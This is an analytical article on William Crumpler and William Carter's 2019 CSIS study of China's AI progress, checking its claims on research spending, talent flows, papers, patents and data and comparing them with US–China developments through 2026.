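# William Crumpler on China's AI progress and US–China technology competition

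## The reports, their authors and China's AI strategy

William Crumpler is a technology policy researcher who worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, D.C. His main work on China concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*, Carter and Crumpler (2019) measured China's progress against its government's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. They found that progress was fast but uneven, and advised the United States to build up its own capacity instead of trying to hold back China's.

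William A. Carter, the first-named author, was deputy director of CSIS's Technology Policy Program and had earlier worked at Goldman Sachs. Crumpler was a research assistant in the same program, with a bachelor's degree in materials science and engineering from North Carolina State University. The two do not say who wrote which parts, so the judgements belong to both. Crumpler later became a research associate in CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program, according to iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism site that republished his articles on facial recognition. CSIS now lists him as a former associate. Before the China study, he had worked with Kinnucan and other colleagues on *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States*, which proposed a national plan in 2018.

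The 2019 study was the fifth in a CSIS series on Chinese innovation. A later volume in the series, *China's Uneven High-Tech Drive*, includes a case study of AI. In its announcement, CSIS credits the volume to "leading U.S. and Chinese experts" without naming them, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Carter or Crumpler wrote for it.

### How the authors gathered their evidence

Carter and Crumpler compiled public statistics on everything from basic research to startup formation and AI adoption, and compared the Chinese numbers with American and other Western ones. Over 18 months they made four trips to China, where they visited facilities and talked to academics, engineers, entrepreneurs, investors, officials and technology executives. They also interviewed people outside the country, including executives of large American platforms who competed directly with Chinese companies.

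Carter and Crumpler warn that almost everyone who knows the subject is biased. Chinese experts and officials "tend to embellish China's achievements", foreign competitors tend to dismiss real milestones, and outside analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the same statistics. Interviewing both Chinese and foreign sources helps, but it doesn't cancel out their biases. Carter and Crumpler mostly leave their interviewees anonymous, so readers often can't tell how much a judgement depends on someone with a stake in it. This matters most for their account of Chinese policy, much of which comes from Chinese officials.

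The series had general support from the Japan External Trade Organization, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, Microsoft, the General Electric Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation. Some of these funders had an obvious interest in open trade with China. American chipmakers sell there, and Carter and Crumpler list Microsoft among the companies with AI research centers in the country. Such funders would welcome their argument that losing access to global markets would hurt AI businesses at home. But the funding is not evidence that any funder chose the topic, saw a draft or changed a conclusion. The money supported the whole series, and CSIS attributes the views solely to the authors.

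### What they forecast

Most of the AI discussed in the 2019 study is machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large data sets and uses them to make predictions or decisions about new data. Deep learning is a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of artificial neurons, simple units of calculation loosely modeled on brain cells.

In 2019 Carter and Crumpler judged that the United States was still ahead in fundamental research and key AI technologies. They wrote that China's short-term goal of parity by 2020 "seems ambitious given where they stand today", but that at its rate of growth, becoming the world's leading AI power by 2030 was "possible, if not a given". CSIS described this finding less precisely on its website, saying that China could become "a world-leading AI power in the coming decades", which omits the 2030 deadline and allows for more than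 one leader.

The 2030 forecast is hard to prove wrong because it gives no probability and is consistent with either outcome. The authors make a firmer claim when they write that China will "almost certainly" keep expanding its AI research, industries and exports, and a still firmer one when they name the specific weaknesses they expect to hold China back.

### The 2017 plan and the ecosystem approach

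Both deadlines come from the New Generation AI Development Plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, dated the plan July 8, 2017 and issued it on July 20, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Carter and Crumpler find four goals in it:

- make China the center of fundamental AI research and theory;
- lead applied research and the development of new AI products and services;
- build a world-leading AI industry at home and dominate global markets;
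- use AI to make traditional industries (manufacturing, banking, construction, mining and others outside the internet economy) more efficient, and move up the global value chain into more profitable work.

The State Council also set three stages. China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level in AI technology and applications by 2020, and to lead by 2030. Accounts of the 2025 target differ. In Carter and Crumpler's account, China was to lead the global AI industry by then and spearhead laws and ethics for it. China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a short legal summary, gives the more modest target of a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, with general world leadership left to 2030. Whether China met the 2025 target therefore depends on which account is used, since it could have made theoretical breakthroughs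 without leading the industry.

Carter and Crumpler call the plan's method an ecosystem approach. Chinese policymakers support skills, research, infrastructure and industrial use together, reasoning that an algorithm is little use to a factory without usable data, a computing service to run it on and staff who understand it. The support for skills includes new AI degrees at elite universities. The support for infrastructure covers the enabling technologies that AI applications depend on, such as cloud computing, 5G networks, sensors and robotics.

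Some targets were specific. In 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for a cloud industry worth more than 430 billion yuan ($60 billion) by 2020. A 2016 robotics plan set a goal of 100,000 domestically made industrial robots by 2020; Chinese factories made 43,600 in 2018.

Carter and Crumpler think the industrial part of China's AI strategy may matter most. Chinese leaders want to avoid the "middle-income trap", in which wages rise too high for a country to compete on cheap labor before its firms can compete on technology. Growth also keeps the Communist Party secure. So in December 2016 the government published a plan for intelligent manufacturing, with incentives for firms that digitize and a program of pilot projects. Carter and Crumpler also note that many Chinese factories automate because they can't find young people willing to do rote assembly-line work. Some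 of the adoption that planners might credit to the plan would therefore have happened without it.

According to Carter and Crumpler, the Chinese plan draws heavily on two reports that the Obama administration published in 2016. They argue that Washington then confined itself mostly to research, while Beijing put money and political effort into all four parts. But much of their evidence for the Chinese effort consists of plans, targets and announced budgets, which are inputs rather than results, and announced budgets are not always spent.

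### Signals, ministries and local officials

A State Council plan does not by itself dictate what private companies do. Unlike the state banks and telecommunications carriers, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, the big internet firms behind much of China's AI, did not develop under the party's direct guidance. Officials from three central bodies, including the powerful National Development and Reform Commission, stressed to Carter and Crumpler that AI policy therefore works differently from traditional central planning. The party uses the plans to signal its priorities to companies that lack direct ties to it, and to build on an industry that already exists.

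Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) note in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

Still, these officials had a motive to play down state control. The United States and China were in a trade war, and Carter and Crumpler report that Chinese policymakers had become quieter about initiatives that provoked a backlash abroad, such as the Thousand Talents Program for recruiting overseas researchers. Elsewhere in the study, Carter and Crumpler mention the government's "top-down approach" to directing research and repeat a worry that it would make China slow to react if AI methods changed. Perhaps the state steers university laboratories more tightly than companies, but they don't try to reconcile the two accounts.

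Sheehan, a researcher who watched the signaling happen, offers better support for the signaling account. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he calls such plans "call-and-response" policies. The leadership announces grand goals and lists hundreds of things to "promote" or "encourage". Officials across the country infer that doing almost anything for the chosen technology will earn them better performance marks and faster promotion. Companies and investors then rush in to get the subsidies.

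Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, collected examples of local public spending on AI after the 2017 plan. A police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on software that tracks people on security cameras. An economic development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved there. Sheehan considers many such projects wasteful individually but thinks that together they sped up the field. He also concedes that nobody can fully separate the effect of a plan from the momentum an industry already had, and that officials sometimes use plans to claim credit for what was happening anyway.

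Carter and Crumpler describe the Chinese state as divided. Several ministries ran their own AI initiatives, while much of the direct support for developers came from city governments, where party officials compete for advancement. Williams (2025) supports their point about local funding, reporting in *Winning the Defining Contest* that local governments provided two-thirds of China's public science and technology funding in 2022.

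Williams's main example is Hefei, an inland city that began redirecting its resources to high-tech manufacturing in 2008. It now uses its twelve guidance funds (state-backed venture capital funds) and generous property deals to attract companies. The career incentive applies even to top leaders. Williams notes that Xi Jinping rose through Zhejiang province during its internet boom.

### Did China outspend the United States?

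Carter and Crumpler claim that even a small sample of Chinese investments in AI research and development (R&D) "quickly surpasses" all US government spending on AI R&D, which they put at under $5 billion in 2019. They compare this with $15 billion from Shanghai, $16 billion from Tianjin, $5 billion from one province and $2 billion from Beijing.

The $38 billion and $5 billion figures aren't directly comparable. The authors say Shanghai and Tianjin planned to spend their money over ten years, while the American figure covers one. Per year, the two cities' planned spending comes to (15 + 16) ÷ 10 = $3.1 billion, which is less than $5 billion.

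The authors give no period for the other two commitments. If they also ran for ten years, the whole sample comes to $3.8 billion a year. The total would exceed $5 billion a year only if Beijing and the province spent their combined $7 billion within about three years and eight months.

The American figure has a similar flaw, because it includes the whole of a new $2 billion program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. If that money were spread over five years, for example, the upper US estimate would fall to $3.4 billion. With both countries' figures corrected, the totals are nearly equal, but that result depends on time periods that Carter and Crumpler don't give.

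A second problem is that money for a city's "AI industries" might not fund research at all. Acharya and Arnold (2019), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried to separate out the research spending in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. They published three months after Carter and Crumpler.

They started from the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018 and estimated what share of each category went to AI. For basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation for AI terms and found 1,268 grants, worth 3.1 percent of the grant money. The foundation's own accounts indicated a share of 1.2 to 3.2 percent. For applied work, they read government funding calls covering 594 projects, of which 22 met a strict definition of AI and 85 met a broad one.

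Acharya and Arnold's estimate for defense was mostly guesswork. They assumed that all the science spending the ministry had not itemized was military and that 60 percent of it was R&D, then applied a range of AI shares similar to the civilian ones.

| Public R&D in 2018 | Total spending | Estimated AI share | Estimated AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 billion yuan | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
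| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Defense | up to 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All AI R&D | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

Acharya and Arnold say these numbers indicate only an order of magnitude, a few billion dollars, and they have low to moderate confidence in that estimate. They are more confident that the true figure was not in the tens of billions. One source of the larger numbers was a US Air Force general who said in 2018 that Chinese spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators often quoted her figure as if it covered only public spending on research, though she had not limited it to research or to public money.

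For comparison, the US government planned to spend about $5 billion on AI R&D in fiscal year 2020, $4 billion of it for defense. Acharya and Arnold conclude that China probably wasn't dramatically outspending the United States.

Carter and Crumpler point out that government venture funds, known as guidance funds, controlled hundreds of billions of dollars and that AI had become a top priority for them. Acharya and Arnold looked at 48 guidance funds that plausibly invested in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion, and applied three discounts. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of what they announced, which leaves $209 billion. Even a fast-moving fund invests about a fifth of its capital in a year, which leaves about $40 billion. Most of these funds also cover many technologies besides AI, which reduces the estimate to between $2 billion and $8 billion a year,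 on assumptions that Acharya and Arnold call very generous.

If Shanghai and Tianjin raised their money through guidance funds, and did no better than the average fund, their $3.1 billion a year would be about $1 billion. It is also unfair to add guidance funds to the Chinese total alone, because they buy stakes in companies, as private investors do. The American total would then need to include private investment, and Acharya and Arnold expect that comparison to favor the United States.

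Research budgets in 2018 and 2019 do not support the contrast between Chinese spending and American rhetoric. The case for the ecosystem approach therefore has to rest on its breadth. Chinese governments were paying for more than research, including the use of AI in factories and city services, which American federal policy mostly did not address.

### The AI+ campaign of 2025 and 2026

The State Council used the same method in August 2025 with "AI+", a plan to spread AI through the whole economy. CSET's translation, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), shows that the council addressed the plan to every provincial government and central ministry. Its targets include a 70 percent "penetration rate" for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. Sheehan thinks targets like these are too vague to measure and that their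 real function is to set off a reaction.

Eight central bodies responded quickly, jointly publishing a plan for manufacturing in January 2026, which is available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission both signed it, a change from 2019, when Carter and Crumpler described ministries pursuing separate initiatives, though a joint signature doesn't prove that the rivalry is over. The provinces followed with new five-year plans. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counts more than 1,400 mentions of AI in them, or about 45 per province. The count shows that provincial officials noticed the central government's emphasis on AI, but not how much they will spend on it.

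Local experiments also shape central policy, which Carter and Crumpler leave out. The Jamestown Foundation's *AI Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* traces the "AI+" formula through almost a decade of local trials before central planners adopted it.

The largest difference from 2017 is that less money is available. Local governments used to fund their AI efforts by selling land, and the property slump has cut that income. Sheehan cites figures that show government revenue falling from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies also fell, from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Sheehan thinks many investors lost trust in the government during its crackdown on technology companies. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, likewise describes "cash-strapped local governments" joining the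 AI+ campaign while many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit.

The shortage is uneven, however, and the richest cities have the most AI companies. Shanghai already had an AI investment fund and the first provincial-level regulation on the AI industry. In 2025, according to Fudan University, the city added measures to expand the use of AI and a plan to bring it into government services. In Sheehan's optimistic scenario, a few wealthy cities like Shanghai pay for experiments, and private firms elsewhere copy the ones that make money.

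## Chinese talent and research compared with American

By 2019 China was training many AI specialists. Its education ministry had approved AI majors at 35 elite universities and almost 400 majors in related fields such as robotics and big data. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed more to major AI conferences than any university except Carnegie Mellon. But Carter and Crumpler thought China was losing the best people it trained, mostly to the United States.

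Carter and Crumpler cite two counts of AI specialists from a 2018 report by a Tsinghua institute. China had more than 18,000 specialists, second to the United States with more than 28,000. It ranked sixth in elite specialists, with a fifth as many as the United States. A specialist in the United States was therefore about three times as likely to be elite as one in China, but this ratio is only a rough guide because Carter and Crumpler don't define either category of specialist.

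Conference papers are better evidence, because anyone can look up where their authors studied and work. Of every 100 authors at the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences:

- 25 came from China;
- 15 of those 25 worked or studied at American institutions;
- fewer than 9 of the 25 worked or studied at Chinese ones.

These figures come from MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), but Carter and Crumpler don't mention how small the samples were. MacroPolo, a think tank, looked up 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and scaled up the results. With so few people, the margin of error on the American share is about 12 percentage points, so the 15 could be from 12 to 18. Carter and Crumpler also report that 78 percent of the Chinese authors who attended graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, but that percentage is based on 11 of 14 people.

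MacroPolo also assigned each author to the country where their employer was headquartered. A researcher at Microsoft's Beijing lab therefore counted as working for an American institution, so some of the researchers China had supposedly lost may never have left the country.

The evidence is firmer for the most selective group, the 113 authors whose papers were selected for talks at the conference, because MacroPolo's researchers checked all of them. Ten came from China, and all ten were at American institutions or about to join one. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI, found a similar pattern at the 2017 meeting, where 14 percent of such authors came from China but only 1 percent worked at Chinese institutions.

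### The Thousand Talents Program and American visas

The Chinese government launched the Thousand Talents Program in 2008 to bring Chinese researchers home and to recruit foreign ones. Carter and Crumpler judged that after ten years it had attracted few elite researchers. Their explanation relies heavily on one Chinese AI expert who had stayed in the United States. The expert said that top researchers can win grants abroad without the worries about air quality, food safety, schools and intellectual freedom that come with moving back, and that they want to work near other leaders in their field. Carter and Crumpler inferred that the program appealed mainly to mid-tier researchers, who found it harder to get grants and prestigious posts in the West.

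That is plausible, but someone who stayed abroad is a poor source on why others went home. Across the sciences as a whole, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) counts 31 scientists returning in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the nearly 10,000 who returned over the whole period came from the United States. Neither these figures nor the conference figures show how many researchers would have returned without the program.

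Carter and Crumpler expected American visa policy to give China more AI researchers than Beijing's recruitment program had. The Trump administration was limiting work visas for Chinese citizens and had threatened to cut off student visas too. They reasoned that if the largest foreign market for Chinese AI talent closed, more researchers would end up in China regardless of what Beijing offered them.

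### Where Chinese researchers work now

Established Chinese researchers mostly stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) traced 100 Chinese researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019 and worked at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries. They had lived through visa delays, the pandemic and a series of indictments of Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed.

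The few who leave can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models.

Carter and Crumpler's prediction was more accurate for the next generation of researchers, many of whom seem never to have left China. The Carnegie think tank repeated the NeurIPS study for 2025, and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that more top AI researchers now work in China than in any other country. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an analysis by The Economist of where NeurIPS 2025 authors began their careers.

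| NeurIPS meeting | Authors who came from China | Authors working in China | Authors working in the US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | nearly half | 28% | 42% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2025 | half | 40.6% | 34.2% | City AM; The Information |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable. For example, the newer Carnegie study puts the American share in 2022 at 46.4 percent instead of 42. But such differences are far too small to explain the change since 2019.

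China's gain comes from keeping its own researchers, since it still attracts few foreign ones despite introducing a visa for scientists and offering generous grants over the past two years. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

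IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) cites Damien Ma, the lead author of the Carnegie study, as finding that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States rose over three years. That fits the table if Ma means that these researchers make up a larger share of the American research workforce, which has shrunk as a share of the world's.

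DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, has come far with a mostly home-trained team. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses a public database of research papers to trace the careers of the researchers who wrote the company's papers. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution extends the count to 356 researchers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Most of those who had studied or worked in the United States had returned to China.

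Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave. Their sample can't show how common this is, because researchers who stayed in America are unlikely to appear on a Chinese company's papers. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is biased in the opposite direction, because everyone in it was already working in the United States.

The home-trained share is more reliable, and may be too low. Zegart and Johnston's records list some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. Those entries appear to belong to other people with the same names, and such errors would wrongly show foreign careers for researchers who never left China.

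### Research papers

China has published more AI papers than the United States since 2004, by one count that Carter and Crumpler cite, but they found its research much weaker in quality. In 2018, China scored 236 and the United States 465 in SCImago, a ranking based on citations. These scores look like h-indexes, where a score of 236 means that 236 of a country's papers have at least 236 citations each. Citations take years to build up, so a score like this tends to understate the quality of a country's research when it is improving quickly.

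The 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) accepted 265 papers from China and 268 from the United States. Chinese researchers had submitted 30 percent more papers than American researchers, so a Chinese paper was about three-quarters as likely to be accepted as an American one (265 ÷ 1.3 ÷ 268 = 0.76).

Carter and Crumpler also searched for work on five newer methods that might shape the next generation of AI:

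- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward;
- transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task for another;
- unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data that nobody has labeled;
- one-shot learning, which works from a single example;
- meta learning, in which a system gets better at learning itself.

Chinese researchers published more papers than Americans on three of the five topics in 2018. Between 2016 and 2018, they wrote 26 highly cited papers across all five, and Americans wrote 29. That difference is too small to rank the two countries, and a keyword search can easily miss relevant work. Still, the counts were an early sign that the gap in quality was narrower in newer areas of the field.

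That gap has since mostly closed. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, another leading AI conference, mainland China had about 44 percent of the papers from the top 50 institutions and the United States about 32 percent, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026). This count gives every institution on a paper full credit, so a paper by two Chinese universities and one American university adds two to China's total and one to America's. When the analyst divided each paper's credit among its institutions, China had 28.1 percent and the United States 28.3 percent.

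China now leads in citations as well as in papers and patent filings, while the United States leads in frontier models and private investment, according to the South China Morning Post's report on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. AI World reports that researchers from Qwen, Alibaba's AI model team, led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025. At the 2018 conference, none of the Chinese authors who gave talks had settled at a Chinese institution.

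### Patents

Carter and Crumpler report that China accounted for 37.1 percent of the world's AI patent applications and the United States for 24.8 percent. But they write that only 37 percent of Chinese patents are still in force after five years, compared with 85.6 percent of American ones, and conclude that many Chinese patents have little value.

The 37 percent figure is a mistake. Carter and Crumpler cite Bloomberg's *China Claims More Patents Than Any Country* (2018), which gives 37 percent as the share of Chinese invention patents that owners had *given up*. Owners had kept about 63 percent. The figures also cover patents of every kind granted in 2013, not just AI patents.

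Owners drop China's two lesser categories of patent much faster. They had given up 61 percent of utility models, which protect small practical improvements, and 91 percent of design patents, which protect a product's appearance. The American patents in the comparison are closest to Chinese invention patents, so the relevant figures are 63 percent for China and 85.6 percent for the United States. Even that may exaggerate the difference in value, because Chinese owners pay a fee every year while American owners pay only once in the first five years.

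Carter and Crumpler make a smaller error when they write that only 23 percent of Chinese patent applications claim a new invention. Bloomberg reports that invention patents made up 23 percent of the patents *granted* in 2017, again in all fields. Invention patents face stricter examination, so their share of applications could well be higher.

Their general point is probably still right. They also found China behind on grant rates, international patents and citations, and a patent lawyer told Bloomberg that Chinese patents were improving every year but were still far from American quality. But the corrected figures make the case weaker than it looks in their report, and the renewal data doesn't support any conclusion about AI patents in particular.

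### Adapting to new methods

Carter and Crumpler worried that top-down direction would slow China down if AI research needed a drastic change of method. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested that researchers might need to "throw it all away and start again".

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, are the closest thing to a test of how Chinese AI research compares with American. American companies led at first, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before DeepSeek existed. Chinese companies adapted quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed a model trained to reason through problems step by step before answering, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

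So central direction did not stop Chinese companies from following a new method, probably in part because the state wasn't directing them closely. DeepSeek is a private company, and its success fits the officials' account of policy as a signal better than it fits top-down control. The state still helped train the people involved. Zegart and Johnston link 53 of the 211 DeepSeek authors they studied to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and its network of institutes.

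Language models are only a partial test of how China would cope with a new AI method, because researchers didn't have to abandon their existing expertise. These models are a form of deep learning, and developers train them partly with reinforcement learning and with methods that need no labeled data. Chinese researchers were already strong in these areas in 2019. How China would cope with a method that made deep learning obsolete is still unknown.

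### The missing chapter on computing power

Carter and Crumpler discuss cloud computing, robotics and 5G at some length but include no section on chips or computing power. They mention specialized hardware and high-performance computing only in passing, among the technologies that the Chinese plan supports. This may be because CSIS had published a separate report on China's semiconductor industry in January 2019.

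Other observers did connect AI to chips at the time. Two months after Carter and Crumpler published, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, released its annual report. Covering the report, TechNode (2019) noted that the AI industry relies on chips and that China's own chipmakers were largely inferior.

The omission matters much more now than in 2019. Developers have improved language models largely by training bigger ones on more data, which takes enormous numbers of advanced chips. They also need chips to test new ideas and serve users. A country with excellent researchers can still fall behind if they can't run enough experiments. Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States has much better access to the best chips, an advantage that American export controls aim to preserve.

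DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $6 million, but that figure covered only the final training run. According to Zegart and Johnston, experts put the true computing costs closer to half a billion dollars. Because of the lower figure, some people take DeepSeek as proof that clever researchers can do without much computing power.

### Rival assessments and the present gap

Carter and Crumpler's view fell between two others from the same period. In June 2019, Ding testified to the same commission that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI. He pointed to American advantages in the quality of research and talent and in the technology's basic layers, including chips.

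Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, were far more alarmed. In the Belfer Center's 2020 paper *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, they called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military uses of AI and thought it was on course to overtake the United States within a decade.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Ding gave most weight to research quality and the underlying technology. Allison and Schmidt gave more to products such as mobile payments and facial recognition, and to the size of China's workforce. They noted that China produced 185,000 computer science graduates a year against 65,000 in the United States, and that four in five Chinese students abroad were now returning home. But of the 14 US-trained NeurIPS authors in MacroPolo's sample, 11 had stayed in America. Top researchers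 were behaving quite differently from students in general, as Carter and Crumpler had argued.

Ding's account described 2019 more accurately. Allison and Schmidt were closer on the direction of research, where China has since caught up or moved ahead by most measures. But they also wrote that "brain power matters more than computing power" in AI, and that claim has held up poorly. They expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced chips for another decade, but they underestimated how much that lead would matter.

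Chinese models are now close behind American ones. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap also varies by task, and Epoch AI (2026) put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

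These estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between the two countries only indirectly. They also leave out unreleased models. The leading American laboratories have stronger models in reserve, so the real gap is probably larger, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally good ones. China now has more of the top researchers and publishes about as much of the leading research, so a shortage of talent no longer explains the gap very well. China's limited computing power is a more likely explanation, along with American investors' much larger spending on AI.

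## Data, products and the use of AI in Chinese industry

AI developers need data as well as talent and computing power, and in 2019 it was common to hear that China's mass of data gave it the lead. Carter and Crumpler agreed that the Chinese internet giants had "huge troves of data" on their users. But they thought much of it was the wrong kind for what China wanted to do. Their argument involves four separate properties of data:

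- volume, which China had in abundance, at least for consumers;
- diversity, meaning how far the data covers different countries, languages and kinds of user;
- access to public data, such as maps and census records, and to industrial data, such as the records of factory machines;
- quality, meaning whether the data is true and complete.

The common view considered only volume.

### Baidu and the shortage of foreign data

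A search engine records what its users look for and how they browse, and its developers use those records to interpret later queries. A company with users in only one country therefore becomes good at serving that country. When it enters another country, it has few local records, so it misreads queries and indexes local pages badly. People there stay with a competitor that works better, and the newcomer never collects the data it would need to improve.

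Carter and Crumpler's main example is Baidu, which had more than two-thirds of the Chinese search market but failed in Japan, Vietnam and Thailand. In 2017 less than 7 percent of its website's visitors came from outside China, while 73 percent of Google's visitors in 2018 came from outside the United States.

These percentages fit the argument but don't prove it. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a Chinese site would have a lower foreign share even if it were equally popular abroad. Google was also well established in many countries before Baidu arrived. The claim that no Chinese internet company had much success abroad was already too broad in 2019, when TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had a large foreign audience.

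Baidu obtained Japanese data by buying the developer of a Japanese keyboard app. It trained on the app's data for seven years before releasing a smart speaker in Japan in 2018. According to Carter and Crumpler, the speaker was the only language-processing product from a Chinese company on sale outside China. Chinese voice assistants worked almost entirely in Mandarin and other Chinese dialects, while Google Assistant supported 30 languages and Apple's Siri 21. Alibaba also sought foreign data, through a traffic and emergency management system in Kuala Lumpur that would give it data from the city's sensors.

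### Maps, public records and false statistics

The Chinese government holds much of the data that developers would find most useful, and it released little of it. Carter and Crumpler cite a 2015 ranking by Open Knowledge International that put China 93rd of 122 countries for open data and the United States 8th. The ranking was four years old by the time they used it, but their examples from mapping are specific:

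- Public maps could not be accurate to better than 5 meters, or show the slope and curvature of roads.
- Navigation products could not store elevations or coordinates that the state considered secret.
- Foreign companies could make maps only in partnership with one of 14 licensed Chinese firms.

A driverless car needs this kind of detail. The rules also kept out foreign companies that might have helped, although this was partly an advantage for Chinese companies with a license.

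Rules on moving data across borders also both helped and hurt Chinese companies. The 2016 Cybersecurity Law and related regulations required companies to store data in China and submit to security checks and source code reviews. These requirements sheltered Chinese companies from competition at home but discouraged foreign partnerships that could have given them more diverse data. Carter and Crumpler thought Chinese firms would suffer more than foreign ones because they had fewer other sources of such data.

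Their evidence on data quality is narrower than their conclusion. They point to manipulated figures for economic growth, pollution, drug trials and crime, and warn that AI systems trained on such data will magnify the errors. This is a serious problem for a system that plans hospitals or predicts crime, but it matters much less to Alibaba, which records its own customers' purchases and has every reason to do so accurately.

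Beijing has since set up a National Data Bureau to oversee data and create a market for it. *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, finds that organizations still keep data to themselves and that local governments protect their own interests. The bureau also pursues "data sovereignty", or keeping Chinese data out of foreign control, so the government is trying to improve access to data inside China while keeping barriers to moving it across the border.

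### Shops, startups and driverless cars

At home, Chinese companies made good use of their consumer data. Alibaba's grocery chain Hema used records from Alibaba's shopping sites and food delivery service to decide where to open stores and what to stock, and its app showed each customer different products. Hema had opened more than 100 stores since 2015. Carter and Crumpler compare this with 13 Amazon Go stores. That makes Amazon look further behind than it was, because it also owned the Whole Foods chain. But they reasonably argue that Alibaba combined data from its different businesses more thoroughly than Amazon did.

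Chinese AI startups raised $4.9 billion in 2017, more than the $4.4 billion raised by American ones, and China's share of the world total rose from 11.3 to 48 percent. In the first half of 2018, Chinese funding fell to less than a third of the American level. The Chinese total for 2017 came from just 19 deals, averaging roughly $260 million each, while the American total came from 155, averaging roughly $28 million. Two or three fewer big Chinese deals would have put the United States ahead that year. More than 90 percent of the funded Chinese startups were losing money.

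Baidu was also far behind on driverless cars. By mid-2019 its cars had driven a little over one million miles in total, while Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had been driving that far every month in 2018. Carter and Crumpler thought Baidu might still get to market quickly with a less advanced car, because Baidu had state support and American regulators might hold Waymo to a standard it could not meet.

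American regulation turned out to be less of an obstacle than feared. Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half the miles its cars drove had no passenger on board.

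Baidu has grown quickly too. Its Apollo Go service drove about 34 million autonomous kilometers in the third quarter of 2026, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on the company's results. That is about 7 million miles a month, or seven times Baidu's total by mid-2019. The company says its "footprint" covers 30 cities, which seems to include places where it is only testing.

Autonomous kilometers and California rides are different measures, so these figures don't show which company is ahead. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a congressional committee, says Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the leaders in the technology. But Baidu moved abroad sooner. It runs a commercial driverless service in Dubai and is testing in London with Uber and Lyft. Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, notes that Waymo reached its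 14 cities before its international expansion.

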